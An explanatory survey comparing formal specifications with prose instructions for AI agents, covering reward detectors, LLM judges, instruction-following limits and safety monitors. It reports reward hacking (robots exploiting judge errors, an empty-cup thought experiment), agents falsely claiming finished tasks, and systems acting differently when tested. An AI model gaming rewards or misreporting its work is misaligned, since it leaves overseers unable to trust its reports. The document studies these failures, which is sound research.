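The instruction "tidy up" doesn't specify whether the drawers count or how clean the room has to be before a robot can stop. A person can often guess from knowing what the room is for and who is coming to visit. A robot without this knowledge may stop too early or do more than was wanted. A formula specifies when the task is done, so its writer has to decide this in advance.

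It can also be unclear which object a sentence refers to, and the matching program can settle this. One LARC description includes the instruction "copy one of the figures and just that figure". That phrase doesn't specify which figure, but the matching program keeps the symmetrical one. Another description refers to the pattern "that is a different color", which a reader has to interpret by looking at the other patterns. The matching program instead specifies how to find it, by removing the black background and the second most common colour and keeping what is left.

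The meaning can also change with the reader. In a later test on the same puzzles, GPT-4 solved one when given the description and the examples, but failed when given only the description. Acquaviva and colleagues attribute the failure to the phrase "drilling a hole", which is ambiguous without the examples. People may also interpret the same instruction differently. A museum conservator told to "be careful with the vase" might put on gloves, while a child might walk around it. The user cannot know how an agent will interpret an instruction without asking it or watching it act.

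### Four tasks in three forms

The request about the vase combines several of these problems. A designer could write G(¬vase_broken), but that would let the robot knock the vase over as long as it didn't break. G(near_vase → slow) is more cautious, but somebody has to define "near" and "slow". Both formulas also treat all violations alike. A user would probably prefer an untouched vase to a chipped one and a chipped one to a smashed one, but no single LTL formula can strictly rank three outcomes that are each certain.

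The sentence covers dangers the designer never considered, such as a cable that could pull the vase off its shelf. Whether the robot notices the cable depends on what it has learned.

| Task | LTL formula | Program | Sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visit the kitchen, then the office | F(kitchen ∧ F office) captures the order and allows any route, but expresses no preference for a short one | Two commands fix the order, and the route depends on the agent's skill at moving | The order is clear, but the sentence may not settle whether a detour is acceptable |
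| Never enter the lab | G(¬lab) captures a permanent ban with no exceptions, even in a fire | Every movement command has to respect the ban, or separate code has to enforce it | A reader may allow sensible exceptions, but may also think the ban ends with the current errand |
| Be careful with the vase | G(near_vase → slow) captures one kind of care and misses dangers that have no proposition | Code can slow the robot near the vase, at a distance and speed that the programmer chose | The request can cover unforeseen dangers, but it sets no exact standard of care |
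| Make it look nicer | No formula is possible until someone defines "nicer", perhaps as F(floor_clear ∧ flowers_on_table), which loses the user's taste | A list of improvements is easy to run, but may not suit the room | The user can say it at once, but the result depends on the reader's taste |

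## How can anyone check that the task was done?

Reinforcement learning needs a score for every attempt, and an agent may make many thousands. If the task is a formula, software can compute each score from the event detector's output. An instruction in natural language has no such procedure, so researchers write a test by hand, train a model to recognize success, or ask a language model to judge. Language models now judge most runs correctly, but agents trained on their judgments can learn to exploit the mistakes, just as agents rewarded by a formula can exploit a faulty detector.

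### Scoring a run with a formula

The co-safe version of the coffee task is ¬lab U (coffee ∧ (¬lab U office)). After each step, software runs the detector, progresses the formula and gives a reward of 1 if the formula has become true, −1 if it has become false, and 0 otherwise. The run ends as soon as the reward is 1 or −1. Pannacci and colleagues use this rule. The table shows two runs that differ only in their last step.

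| Step | Detector output | What remains of the formula | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | nothing | ¬lab U (coffee ∧ (¬lab U office)) | 0 |
| 2 | {coffee} | ¬lab U office | 0 |
| 3, first run | {coffee, office} | true | 1 |
| 3, second run | {coffee, lab} | false | −1 |

The same code can score any other co-safe formula with these propositions, so Vaezipoor and colleagues could train on random formulas without hand-labelled data. But the reward comes only at the end, so an agent that never completes a task by chance has little to learn from.

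### Hand-written tests for sentences

When a task is given as a sentence, a programmer can write a test that reads the simulator's internal state. BabyAI checks instructions such as "go to the red ball" this way. But the programmer has to decide what the words mean. One instruction in *Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward* (Bahdanau, Hill and colleagues, 2018) was to put a red circle north of a blue square. The researchers had to choose whether the circle could be anywhere further up the grid or only in the cell directly above the square, and they arbitrarily chose the latter.

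A test of the final state can also miss what the agent did on the way. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) rechecked agents' work on retail and airline tasks for errors such as unauthorized actions and invented policies. GPT-5's success rate on the retail tasks fell from 79% to 58% once its runs also had to pass these checks. A language model did the checking, and people confirmed 89.3% of 150 sampled assessments. A formula that states only the goal can miss such errors too, unless its writer adds a condition against them, such as ¬refund U identity_checked.

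### Learning what counts as success

Bahdanau and colleagues wanted to avoid programming a test for every instruction, so they trained a reward model alongside the agent. The reward model receives an instruction and a picture of a grid with coloured blocks, and estimates the probability that the picture shows the instruction completed. If the estimate is above 0.5, the agent gets a reward of 1.

The reward model learns from examples of success, taken from a fixed collection of instructions paired with finished scenes, and examples of failure, taken from the agent's own recent scenes. As the agent improves, more of its scenes are successes mislabeled as failures. The best version therefore discarded the 75% of the agent's scenes that the reward model rated highest and used only the rest.

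On 990 instructions about spatial relations, the reward model's accuracy peaked at 99.5%. The agent completed 99.5% of its tasks, compared with 99.9% for the best agent trained on the programmed test. In a separate experiment, the agent did equally well on instructions left out of training. The best results required more than 100,000 examples of finished scenes. With 8,000, the agent succeeded only about 60% of the time. Most of these instructions were formal expressions whose structure determined the network's layout, but a version that read them as plain strings still reached 97.5%.

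Bahdanau and colleagues did not write a test for a second set of tasks, which involved arranging blocks into shapes. Although the reward was learned, someone still had to check that it rewarded the right thing, so they looked at the final grid in 200 episodes and judged 58% of them correct (92% with four blocks and 24% with eight).

Early in training, the reward model had a false-positive rate of 20% to 50%, yet the agent still learned. Bahdanau and colleagues think these errors may have helped by making the first rewards easier to earn. Further training could also correct the errors, because a scene that wrongly earned a reward could later become an example of failure. Reward models that stay fixed while the agent trains can't be corrected this way.

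### How accurate are language models as judges?

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, had people label 931 attempts by AI agents at tasks in phone apps. They then tested six judging methods, each with five different language models. Accuracy ranged from 76% to 91%, while pairs of human annotators agreed 88.4% of the time before discussing their differences.

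*EVIDENT* (2026) reports similar figures for agents that operate graphical interfaces. Three judge models gave the same label as people in 88% to 92% of cases. They rarely disagreed with people about whether the agent had done the task, but disagreed more often about whether it had found enough evidence for its claims.

A judge can have high average accuracy and still do poorly on the most misleading failures. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) studied runs in which an agent claims to have finished but the system's records show otherwise, as when a customer-service agent announces a refund it never issued. He measured how often a judge gives a randomly chosen success a better score than a randomly chosen false claim. This measure, AUROC, is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect judge.

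No combination of five judge models and five prompts scored above 0.65 on the customer-service tasks, and giving the judges a checklist or the full task specification did not solve the problem. Confident closing phrases made judges rate a run as more complete, regardless of what the agent had done. A simple word-frequency classifier trained on labelled runs scored 0.83 on new tasks. The judges included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which newer models have since replaced, so current judges may do better.

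### What agents learn from a judge's mistakes

Wang and colleagues also trained the same small phone agent with each of four sources of reward. The table shows how often each source agreed with human labels and the best success rate the agent reached after training with it.

| Source of reward | Agreement with people | Success on easy tasks | Success on all 116 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written test | 94.6% | 54.6% | 36.8% |
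| GPT-5-mini | 92.2% | 45.4% | 30.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.8% | 42.6% | 27.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 88.8% | 39.9% | 26.4% |

More accurate judges produced better agents. However, the final evaluation also used the hand-written test to identify successful runs, which may have given the agent trained on that test part of its lead.

Exploitation is clearer in robotics. In *RoboReward* (2026), Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a model designed for robotics, gave full marks to a robot that was holding a toy monkey above a towel and had not clearly put it down. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), a robot training on a nut-assembly task earned more and more reward from a vision-language model without completing the task. *SOLE-R1* (2026) reports that when general-purpose models such as GPT-5 and Gemini supplied a robot's reward, they mostly failed in this way.

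Anyone who measured real success would notice such a failure. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) report one that is easier to miss. They trained a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. Some versions got their reward from Robometer, a model that compares camera images with the instruction, and others from the simulator's record of task completion. The table shows the success rate before training and the change afterwards, in percentage points.

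| | Middle drawer opened | Upper drawer opened instead |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.2% | 14.1% |
| Change with Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| Change with the simulator's record | +13.9 | +1.6 |
| Change with corrected Robometer | +14.1 | +1.9 |

Training with Robometer seemed to be working because success rose, but the robot also opened the wrong drawer much more often. On a physical robot arm, wrong-drawer failures rose from 8.3% of trials to 24.2% after training with Robometer, compared with 10.0% after training with the simulator's record.

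Robometer's AUROC was 0.850 for telling successes from all failures, but only 0.539, close to the 0.5 expected by chance, for telling them from wrong-drawer failures. This weakness had little effect on the overall figure because wrong-drawer failures made up just 17% of failures before training: 0.17 × 0.539 + 0.83 × 0.914 = 0.850. The 0.914 is the AUROC for all other failures, calculated from the other figures.

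Luo and colleagues explain the increase with a result about training that penalizes an agent for moving too far from its original behaviour. The ideal new policy gives each outcome o a probability proportional to

p(o) × exp(r(o)/β),

where p(o) is the outcome's original probability, r(o) is its reward and β sets the strength of the penalty. For illustration, let successes score 0.8, wrong-drawer failures 0.7 and other failures 0.1, with β = 0.5. If these outcomes start at 17%, 14% and 69%, they end at about 37%, 25% and 37%. Wrong-drawer failures become more common even though successes score higher, because both replace failures that score much lower.

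The researchers corrected Robometer by editing the images before it scored them, putting every object that the instruction did not name back in its original place. Opening the upper drawer then no longer looked like progress. This makes Robometer behave more like a detector for one proposition, *middle_drawer_open*. The simulator's record also detects that proposition, but it does so perfectly, so the experiment does not show how a learned detector would compare with Robometer.

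### A detector that accepts an empty cup

Suppose a *coffee* detector was trained on images in which every cup in the robot's hand was full, so it reports *coffee* whenever the robot holds a cup. The robot can fill a cup at the machine and reach the office in 30 steps, or take an empty cup from a shelf and get there in 10.

With either a full or an empty cup, the formula progresses to true and the robot earns a reward of 1. If each step of delay multiplies the reward by 0.95, the reward is about 0.21 for the full cup, which takes 30 steps, and about 0.60 for the empty cup, which takes 10. Training therefore favours the empty cup. Even with no mistake in the formula or its progression, the software can record success in every run while nobody gets any coffee.

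An ordinary accuracy test could miss the problem, much as Robometer's overall score did. If one test image in a hundred shows an empty cup in the robot's hand, the detector can be wrong about every such image and still be 99% accurate, even though every delivery after training depends on that kind of image.

Random errors matter too, because progression never restores a part of the formula that it has removed. If the detector wrongly reports *coffee* on 1% of steps, independently, the chance of at least one false report in 100 steps is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. One false report reduces F(coffee ∧ F office) to F office. When a formula bans something, missed detections are the greater danger. If the *lab* detector fails in dim light, the robot can cross a dark lab without a penalty.

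These errors are at least easy to trace. Someone who receives an empty cup can replay the run, see that *coffee* became true at the shelf, and retrain the detector for it with pictures of empty cups. The correction applies to every formula that contains *coffee*.

### Learning detectors from labelled runs

In Ground-Compose-Reinforce, Li and colleagues reward agents using only learned detectors of propositions. Their grid world has five propositions, for three colours and two shapes, and they trained the detectors on 5,000 random runs of 100 steps each. For a simulated robot working with two drawers and three boxes, they collected 350 runs by steering it by hand. A hand-written function labelled the propositions at each step, though people could have done this.

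To learn a new task, the agent practises with rewards that a reward machine computes from the detectors' output. Since a robot almost never opens a drawer by chance, the system also learns to estimate how close the agent is to making each proposition true or false. It combines these estimates much as CERLLA combines its skills, and rewards the agent for getting closer. Without these extra rewards, the agent scored zero on every robot task.

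The researchers compared this system with a reward model trained on the same runs to predict the reward for each whole task. The table shows each agent's return according to the true labels.

| Task | Highest known | Learned detectors | Whole-task reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red, green and blue triangles, in order | 1 | 1.00 | 0 |
| All six objects, with the colours in order | 1 | 0.94 | 0 |
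| Three colours in order, avoiding triangles | 1 | 1.00 | −0.14 |
| Find the green box and lift it | 1 | 0.61 | 0 |
| Hold up the red box as long as possible | about 1,538 | 1,538 | 0 |

In the robot's world, the whole-task model gave the agent high rewards for behaviour that earned almost no reward under the true labels. In the grid world, it mostly predicted rewards near zero, probably because the random runs contained few successes. The learned detectors needed only examples of each proposition, not of a finished task.

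This is good evidence for building a reward from separately learned parts. But the whole-task model read no sentences and had a separate output for each task, and Li and colleagues did not test a language-based reward such as Robometer. They warn that wrongly recognized propositions could still lead to harmful behaviour, and that an attacker could design inputs to fool a detector.

### Learning detectors from the final score

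Pannacci and colleagues trained a detector without labelling any images. Their agent practised on 10,000 formulas and received only rewards of 1, −1 or 0. If a run of "get coffee, then go to the office" earns a reward of 1, one image must have shown the coffee and a later one the office. Over many runs and formulas, this information can determine what each proposition looks like.

The detector gives each proposition p a probability P(p | sₜ) at step t. Software uses these to update the probability of being in each state of the task's automaton:

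qₜ = Σₚ P(p | sₜ) · qₜ₋₁Tₚ.

Here qₜ lists the probabilities of the automaton's states, and the matrix Tₚ describes how proposition p changes the state. The software predicts the reward from qₜ, compares it with the real one, and uses the error to adjust the detector. With only one task, a detector can predict the right rewards while confusing some propositions, but this is harder when many tasks use the same propositions in different ways.

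In a grid world with five kinds of item, the detector became accurate within the first 5% of training. The table compares the agent's average return with that of an agent given a perfect detector.

| Tasks | Learned detector | Perfect detector |
|---|---|---|
| Grid, items in order | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Grid, with an item to avoid | 0.990 | 0.992 |
| Grid, longer tasks with an item to avoid | 0.767 | 0.745 |
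| Continuous world, zones in order | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Continuous world, two sequences instead of one | 0.930 | 0.983 |
| Continuous world, with a zone to avoid | −0.008 | 0.002 |

Both agents failed in the last row even though the learned detector was more than 95% accurate, so recognizing the zones was not the main difficulty.

The method still needs a correct score for every training run, and in these experiments the software computed it from the true labels. The agent used the learned detector only to track its progress, so it could not earn reward by exploiting its own detector's errors, whereas an agent trained with Ground-Compose-Reinforce could. The propositions were also simple, since each described where the agent was and only one could be true at a time. Pannacci and colleagues leave other kinds of propositions, such as whether a cup is full, to future work. They also did not compare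 the method with language-based rewards.

### How far can errors be isolated?

If the formula is right, a wrong score must come from a proposition that was detected incorrectly. For the coffee task, someone can test the detectors for *coffee*, *office* and *lab* separately, with images chosen to confuse each one. A language model that judges the sentence has to recognize the objects, follow the order and notice any violation in a single judgment. A wrong verdict doesn't show which step failed, and correcting the model on one sentence may not help with the next.

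A task described in a sentence can also be checked this way if the sentence is first translated into a formal specification. Li and colleagues asked OpenAI's o3 to turn English descriptions of four grid-world tasks into reward machines, and it translated each one correctly in all five attempts. GPT-4o failed every attempt at the most complex task. After the translation, the detectors check the run, so the language model can make mistakes only in the translation.

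The errors that Wang and colleagues catalogued suggest how much a formula might help. With Qwen as the judge, at least four of the five methods misjudged each of 78 runs. The judges accepted an incomplete result in 27 of these runs and overlooked a constraint, such as "nearest", in another 27. A correct formula becomes true only when the whole task is done, unless a detector is wrong. But it would still need a detector for "nearest", and detectors for the 17 cases in which the screen merely looked right.

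Dividing a task into parts does not guarantee better judgments. In one method Wang and colleagues tested, the language model listed the states a task required and then checked each one. With all five language models, this method was less accurate than a simple judge. The model drew up a new list for each task, so there was no fixed set of detectors to test and correct beforehand.

Ground-Compose-Reinforce provides the strongest support for the formal approach, because both of its reward systems learned from the same runs. But none of these experiments trained the same agent on the same tasks once with learned detectors and once with a language model as judge. There is good reason to think errors are easier to find and correct with a formula, but no direct evidence that there are fewer of them or that agents exploit them less.

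## What does this imply for instructing general-purpose AI systems?

People instruct general-purpose AI systems almost entirely in ordinary sentences. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models and OpenAI's Model Spec are long prose documents that describe how each company's models should behave. Companies that build products on these models add a system prompt, standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message.

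In the experiments with small agents, formal notation helped mainly because it let other software track the task, combine skills or check the result. Large language models might respond differently, because they have already learned from huge amounts of prose and code.

### Pseudo-code instead of prose

Pseudo-code is an outline that looks like a program but can't be run by a computer. Mishra, Kumar and colleagues (2023) rewrote the instructions for 132 language tasks in this form in *Prompting with Pseudo-Code Instructions*. For judging whether a review is positive, they wrote a function that returns "positive" if `sentiment_is_positive(sentence)` is true. They left `sentiment_is_positive` undefined, so the model still had to understand the English words in the function's name.

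One study tested pseudo-code instructions on four models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. On classification tasks, pseudo-code raised the F1 score, which penalizes both missed cases and false alarms, by 7 to 16 points out of 100. The largest CodeGen model rose from 21.5 to 37.5, barely above the 36.2 that a program would have scored by always giving the most common answer. English descriptions and comments in the pseudo-code contributed to the gain. None of the models had learned to follow instructions the way current assistants have, so these results are mainly of historical interest.

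Most users wouldn't want to write pseudo-code. In *Training with Pseudo-Code for Instruction Following*, Kumar, Murthy and colleagues (2025) let the user write prose and trained the model to restate the request as pseudo-code before answering. They trained six base models of 7 to 8 billion parameters this way and compared them with versions trained on the same requests and answers without the pseudo-code. For three of the models, the table lists the score without pseudo-code training first and the score with it second.

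| Model | Instructions for agents (AgentIF) | Accumulating constraints (FollowBench) | Arithmetic problems (GSM8K) | Everyday situations (HellaSwag) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.32 → 0.42 | 0.40 → 0.47 | 0.33 → 0.61 | 0.71 → 0.71 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.31 → 0.42 | 0.40 → 0.47 | 0.52 → 0.72 | 0.81 → 0.52 |
| Granite 8B Code | 0.30 → 0.38 | 0.38 → 0.31 | 0.09 → 0.59 | 0.47 → 0.40 |

Kumar and colleagues report relative gains of 8% to 21% across the instruction-following tests. The gains in arithmetic were larger, although a school arithmetic problem contains few instructions a model could overlook. This suggests that part of the benefit came from restating the problem before answering, regardless of the notation. Training another version of the model to restate each request in plain English would have tested this.

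Code may also be better than prose for teaching a model a procedure that it must later carry out from memory. In *Programming by Backprop* (2025), Qwen3-14B first learned to connect instructions with behaviour on one set of programs, then trained on the instructions alone for another set. It executed the new programs correctly 37% of the time on average, and it learned algorithms better from Python code than from equivalent prose. The paper suggests this is because the prose was wordier and possibly ambiguous, or because models have had more practice reasoning from code. An algorithm has an exact correct output, though, so the result doesn't show that code would be better for teaching a model honesty or tact.

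### How many instructions can a model follow?

A model may understand each of the many instructions in a long prose document and still fail to follow them all. *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues, 2025) introduced IFScale, a test in which a model writes a business report that must include up to 500 given words. When given 500 words, the best of 20 models included 68% of them. With 150 to 200 words, models were noticeably more likely to miss those near the end of the list.

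These figures went out of date within a year. In a May 2026 rerun, Arize's *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions*, some newer models included all 500 words. GPT-5.5 included about 99% of the words when given up to 5,000, except for one dip at 4,000. The source is an informal blog post by a company that sells monitoring software, but the rerun also reproduced the original results on three older models.

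Other kinds of instruction remain much harder. In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, Vasileva (2026) tested 15 models on combinations of 36 types of constraint, such as avoiding a letter, writing exactly three paragraphs, or keeping every word under a certain length. A program checked each answer. GPT-5.5 did best, but when given seven constraints, it met all of them less than half the time. Twelve of the 15 models fell below half with three constraints or fewer.

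The two results for GPT-5.5 seem to conflict only because they use different measures. A report that includes 99% of 5,000 words still leaves out 50 of them, so it would fail a test that required every word. Small failure rates also compound, as they did over the moves in the Towers of Hanoi. If a model follows each of seven instructions 90% of the time and its failures are independent, it will follow all seven only 48% of the time. With 20 instructions, it would have to follow each one about 99.7% of the time to follow them all 95% of the time. Vasileva found that failures were close to independent, so selecting or arranging the constraints cleverly did not prevent the decline.

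The kind of instruction matters as well. A model can include a required word by using it once, anywhere in the report, but an exact word count depends on everything it writes. Vasileva found that each added constraint reduced success on structural constraints, relative to its original level, by twice as much as success on constraints on individual words. Planning before writing didn't help, and correcting the answer afterwards or trying five times let the model handle only one or two more constraints.

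In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) tested whether the layout of instructions matters by giving five models between 10 and 160 rules as a formatted list, plain text, flowing prose or a table. By 80 rules, every answer broke at least one rule, whatever the model or format. This result, from a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, is weak evidence that format is unimportant. Even a model that followed each of 80 rules 95% of the time would follow all of them in fewer than 2% of attempts, and each combination had only 20 attempts. All the formats could therefore score zero even if one of them helped a good deal.

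*Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) provides a third measure, using equally simple instructions. Each was to replace one word with another in a meaningless text. GPT-4o mini, a small and now old model, could follow about 37 of these instructions at once while making 95% of the replacements correctly.

| Experiment | Instructions | What counts as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaroslawicz and colleagues | 500 words to include | Share of words included | 68% for the best model of 2025 |
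| Arize | Up to 5,000 words to include | Share of words included | About 99% for GPT-5.5 |
| Vasileva | 7 mixed constraints | All constraints met | Under 50% for GPT-5.5 |
| Eliav | 80 mixed rules | All rules met | 0% for all five models |
| Kutomanov | About 37 word replacements | Share of replacements made correctly | 95% for GPT-4o mini |

The way answers are checked can hide failures to follow instructions. Kutomanov cites an experiment by Harada and colleagues in which models received ten instructions at once. When a language model judged the answers, 65.7% passed as following all ten, but when a program checked them, only 21.3% did. Many everyday instructions, such as "be polite", can't be checked by a program, so the judge's mistakes on them can't be corrected that way.

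Reminders can help. In another study Kutomanov describes, requirements accumulated over conversations of up to 20 turns, and repeating all of them at the end raised compliance by 22.3 percentage points. Small agents benefited similarly from an up-to-date formula, although the reminder was in prose and kept every requirement, including old ones.

### Conflicts, placement and priority

Real instructions, unlike lists of words, can interfere with each other. The instructions in *AGENTIF* (2025), taken from real agent applications, average 1,723 words and about 12 constraints. Models rarely follow the longest ones perfectly, and the paper advises developers to split such tasks into parts with shorter instructions. Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy (2025) found in *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* that conflict between instructions explains an important part of the decline in compliance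 as their number grows. Their method of correcting an answer after the model has written it improved compliance by up to 7 points with two instructions and up to 4 with ten.

The position of a rule can matter more than its wording. *Measuring What a Specification Determines* (2026) reports an experiment in which two models wrote software from a specification containing one fixed rule. Moving the rule raised compliance from 23% to 42%, and stating it in both places led to lower compliance than stating it only in the better one. Nearly all of these differences came from one model. The other complied 3% to 6% of the time wherever the rule appeared. An author therefore can't assume that a rule will work better in a given position, or when repeated, without testing it on the model that will use it.

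A formula joins its requirements with "and", so a conflict between two of them makes the whole task impossible. Prose documents for language models usually deal with conflict by ranking the rules. OpenAI's Model Spec, for example, gives instructions different levels of authority. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) includes a judging prompt that spells out a ranking of this kind:

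| Level | Who can override a rule at this level |
|---|---|
| Root | No system message, developer or user |
| System | A system message only |
| Developer | A developer, explicitly |
| User | A developer or a user, explicitly |
| Guideline | Explicit instructions or mere hints, such as context or the user's history |

A rule stops applying when it conflicts with "the letter or the intent" of a rule with more authority. The ranking is precise enough that a short program could compare the levels of two rules, but it takes a reader's judgment to decide whether a user's joke about hating bullet points is a hint that overrides a guideline, or whether a request goes against the intent of a root rule.

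### Plans that mix keywords with sentences

An interpreter was the main reason that programs worked better than sentences for small agents. Srivastava, Khojastepour and colleagues (2026), in *RunAgent*, built an interpreter for plans that consist mostly of ordinary sentences. Their language reserves a few keywords. IF introduces a condition, GOTO jumps to another step, and FORALL repeats a step for every item in a list. The prefixes PYTHON, TOOL and LLM determine whether the system carries out a step with code, an existing tool or the language model. A plan for arranging a meeting might read:

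```
1. FORALL people in the request, list the half-hours when they are free.
2. PYTHON: find the earliest half-hour that is on every list.
3. IF there is no such half-hour, say so and GOTO 5.
4. Propose that half-hour.
5. End.
```

Srivastava and colleagues added FORALL because they found that language models often carry out a repeated instruction for only some of the items. RunAgent expands the first step into one substep per person, so the model receives a separate instruction for each. Before starting, it also lists constraints from the task, such as the length of the meeting. After each step, language models check the result against the relevant constraints, and RunAgent tries again if they find a violation.

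The table compares RunAgent with GPT-4o, the model it runs on. In the middle column, GPT-4o received the same kind of plan and had to carry it out without an interpreter. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Task | GPT-4o alone | GPT-4o with a plan | RunAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduling meetings | 58.3 | 46.9 | 81.1 |
| Planning trips | 3.1 | 6.7 | 14.7 |
| Statistics problems | 72.2 | 70.8 | 80.6 |
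| Calculus problems | 70.7 | 65.9 | 78.1 |
| Differential equations | 50.0 | 42.0 | 62.0 |

GPT-4o did worse with a plan than without one on four of the five tasks. Srivastava and colleagues think the plan drew the model away from solving the problem directly but didn't make it complete every step. The plan helped when other software made the model follow it step by step, much as programs did with the agents in the Minecraft-like world.

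Turning off the constraint checks lowered the scheduling score from 81.1% to 75.4%, so most of the gain came from the rest of the system, which includes the keywords, the generated code, the filtering of earlier results and error correction. The main comparisons don't test these parts separately, and an interpreter that read numbered sentences without any keywords might have done nearly as well. A better model can also matter more than a better procedure. On trip planning, Gemini 1.5 Pro on its own scored 34.8%, more than twice RunAgent's score.

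RunAgent's control flow is less exact than a programming language's. A language model evaluates the condition after IF, and other language models check whether a step violates a constraint. If a step keeps failing, RunAgent accepts an unchecked answer and moves on. A user can therefore predict the order of the steps, but not whether the system will take the right branch or satisfy every constraint.

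### Programs that models write for robots

The user doesn't have to write the formal part. The survey of robot programs by Li and colleagues describes a range of ways for a language model to direct a robot. At one end is SayCan, which chooses one skill at a time from a fixed list, based on how well the skill's description fits the request and how likely the skill is to work in the current situation. At the other end is Code as Policies, in which the user still gives the task as a sentence and the model writes a Python program that locates objects, calculates positions and calls the robot's movement commands.

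A program of this kind remains after the robot has finished, so someone can read it, correct it and use it again. Li and colleagues give the example of a robot that misses the handle of a coffee pot and closes its gripper on the air beside it. The agent rereads its program, finds that it aimed at the centre of the pot, and changes the target to the handle. Correcting the same mistake in an end-to-end network would usually require more training, because there is no single line that sets the target.

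A user can't tell from reading the program whether it does what they wanted. Li and colleagues argue that trustworthy evidence about how programs behave is still hard to get, even as writing them becomes easier. They cite a test called FailBench, in which vision-language models judged whether a robot had succeeded. The best of 13 detectors reached a balanced accuracy of 0.77, where guessing would give 0.5.

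Formal checks can be wrong too. The developers of another system, OpenRUA, analysed its failed attempts and found that about a quarter involved a mismatch between the instruction and the test. The test either required something the instruction never mentioned or contradicted the instruction. In these cases, the robot may have followed the instruction and still failed the formal test.

### Checking constraints outside the prompt

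A formula can also control a language model without being part of its instructions. Yang, Raman and colleagues (2023), in *Plug in the Safety Chip*, placed an LTL monitor between a language model and a household robot. A person states the safety constraints in English, a translator based on Lang2LTL turns them into formulas, and someone who knows LTL checks the translation. Software then joins the formulas with "and" and converts them into an automaton.

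Whenever the model proposes an action, the monitor works out which propositions the action would change and whether the automaton permits this. If the action would break a constraint, the monitor blocks it. A language model then explains the violation to the agent, which proposes something else. In one example, the task is to go to the toilet, and the constraints require the agent to enter the living room before the bathroom and the bedroom before the living room:

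(¬bathroom U living_room) ∧ (¬living_room U bedroom).

| Proposed action | Result |
|---|---|
| Walk to the bathroom | Blocked, because the agent has not been in the living room |
| Walk to the living room | Blocked, because the agent has not been in the bedroom |
| Walk to the bedroom | Allowed |
| Walk to the living room | Allowed |
| Walk to the bathroom | Allowed |

Yang and colleagues compared this system with an agent that received the same constraints as sentences in its prompt and had to follow them on its own. Both used GPT-4 and attempted 20 tasks in a simulated home, each with five constraints that the agent could satisfy while completing the task. The researchers report that the system with the monitor follows its constraints strictly and handles complex ones well.

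This is a direct comparison of constraints in logic with constraints in prose, but the monitor had a large advantage. It got the location and state of every object from the simulator, while the other agent had to work out the consequences of its actions from text. A monitor with perfect information blocks every violation of its formulas by design. Early detection depends, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge, on knowing perfectly which propositions are true and how each action changes them, and a robot in a real kitchen does not have that knowledge.

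The monitor also enforces mistakes in the formulas. One published example translates an instruction not to pick up a pie before putting fish in the fridge as

¬grabbed(pie) U in(salmon, freezer).

In ordinary English, someone who touches neither the pie nor the fish has followed this instruction. The formula, however, also requires the robot to put the salmon in the freezer, because of the same property of "until" that misled many of the students who learned LTL. When the agent finishes, the monitor accepts the run only if the automaton has reached an accepting state, so it would reject a run in which the robot watered the plants and left the food alone. Yang and colleagues rely on an expert to catch such errors, but even researchers who have used LTL sometimes misread short formulas.

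Li and colleagues list several later systems, including RoboGuard and SafeGate, among the checks that can replace trials on a physical robot. In their survey, formal checks work alongside simulators and learned judges, and each method can establish different things about a program.

### Should powerful systems have formal specifications?

Some researchers want to apply this approach to the most capable AI systems. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple and colleagues propose three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification describes which effects are acceptable, and a verifier supplies a proof that the system meets the specification. If π is the system, M the world model and φ the specification, the verifier has to prove something like

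P(π violates φ in M) ≤ ε,

where ε is a very small probability.

The best argument for this is that a proof covers every situation in the world model, while testing covers only the situations someone has tried. A capable system will meet situations that no tester thought of, and it may behave differently when it detects a test. Checking a proof is also much easier than finding one, so people could let an AI system they don't trust search for the proof and then check it with simple software they do trust.

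Critics have two main objections. The first is that many of the most important harms have no formal definition. Engineers can define "the reactor stays below this temperature", but nobody has a detector for "the model manipulated a lonely user" or "the advice weakened a democracy". The OpenRUA analysis gives this objection some support from a much easier field, moving objects on a table. If a formal test can fail to match its instruction there, the mismatch can be far greater when the harm is manipulating people.

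The second objection is that the proof holds only in the world model, and nobody has an adequate model of the world in which a general-purpose system acts. The probability of a real violation can be as high as

ε + P(M is wrong in a way that matters).

Suppose the proof gives ε as one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the model leaves out something important. The overall guarantee then only limits the risk of failure to about 1%, and a better proof would not improve it. The household monitor avoided this problem because it ran in a simulator that could report the state of every object.

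Supporters of formal specifications can answer that the specification could cover only a few catastrophic harms and leave other human values to other methods. Where nobody knows how something behaves, the world model can allow a wide range of possibilities, and the system must be safe in all of them. This answer is strongest for systems with a narrow job, such as controlling a power station. For an assistant that browses, writes software and gives advice, this requirement might rule out almost every action, because nearly any message could have a harmful effect in at least one of those possibilities.

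Defenders of prose point to cases that nobody foresaw. Suppose a hospital robot is told "never enter the lab". If it is also told the reason, that the lab contains dangerous chemicals, it can work out that it should avoid a corridor where someone has spilled them. It might also enter the lab to warn a person who has not heard a fire alarm. The formula G(¬lab) gets both cases wrong because it permits entering the corridor and forbids entering the lab to give the warning. Anthropic's constitution mostly takes the prose approach. It gives reasons for the behaviour it asks for and generally favours judgment over fixed rules, but it keeps a few absolute prohibitions.

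Supporters of formal methods can reply that a system able to make good exceptions can also make bad ones. A user might persuade it that there is a fire. Whether a strict rule is better depends on two risks. Let a be the probability that a justified exception arises and b the probability that the agent makes an unjustified one. The strict rule does less harm when

a × (harm from refusing the justified exception) < b × (harm from making the unjustified one).

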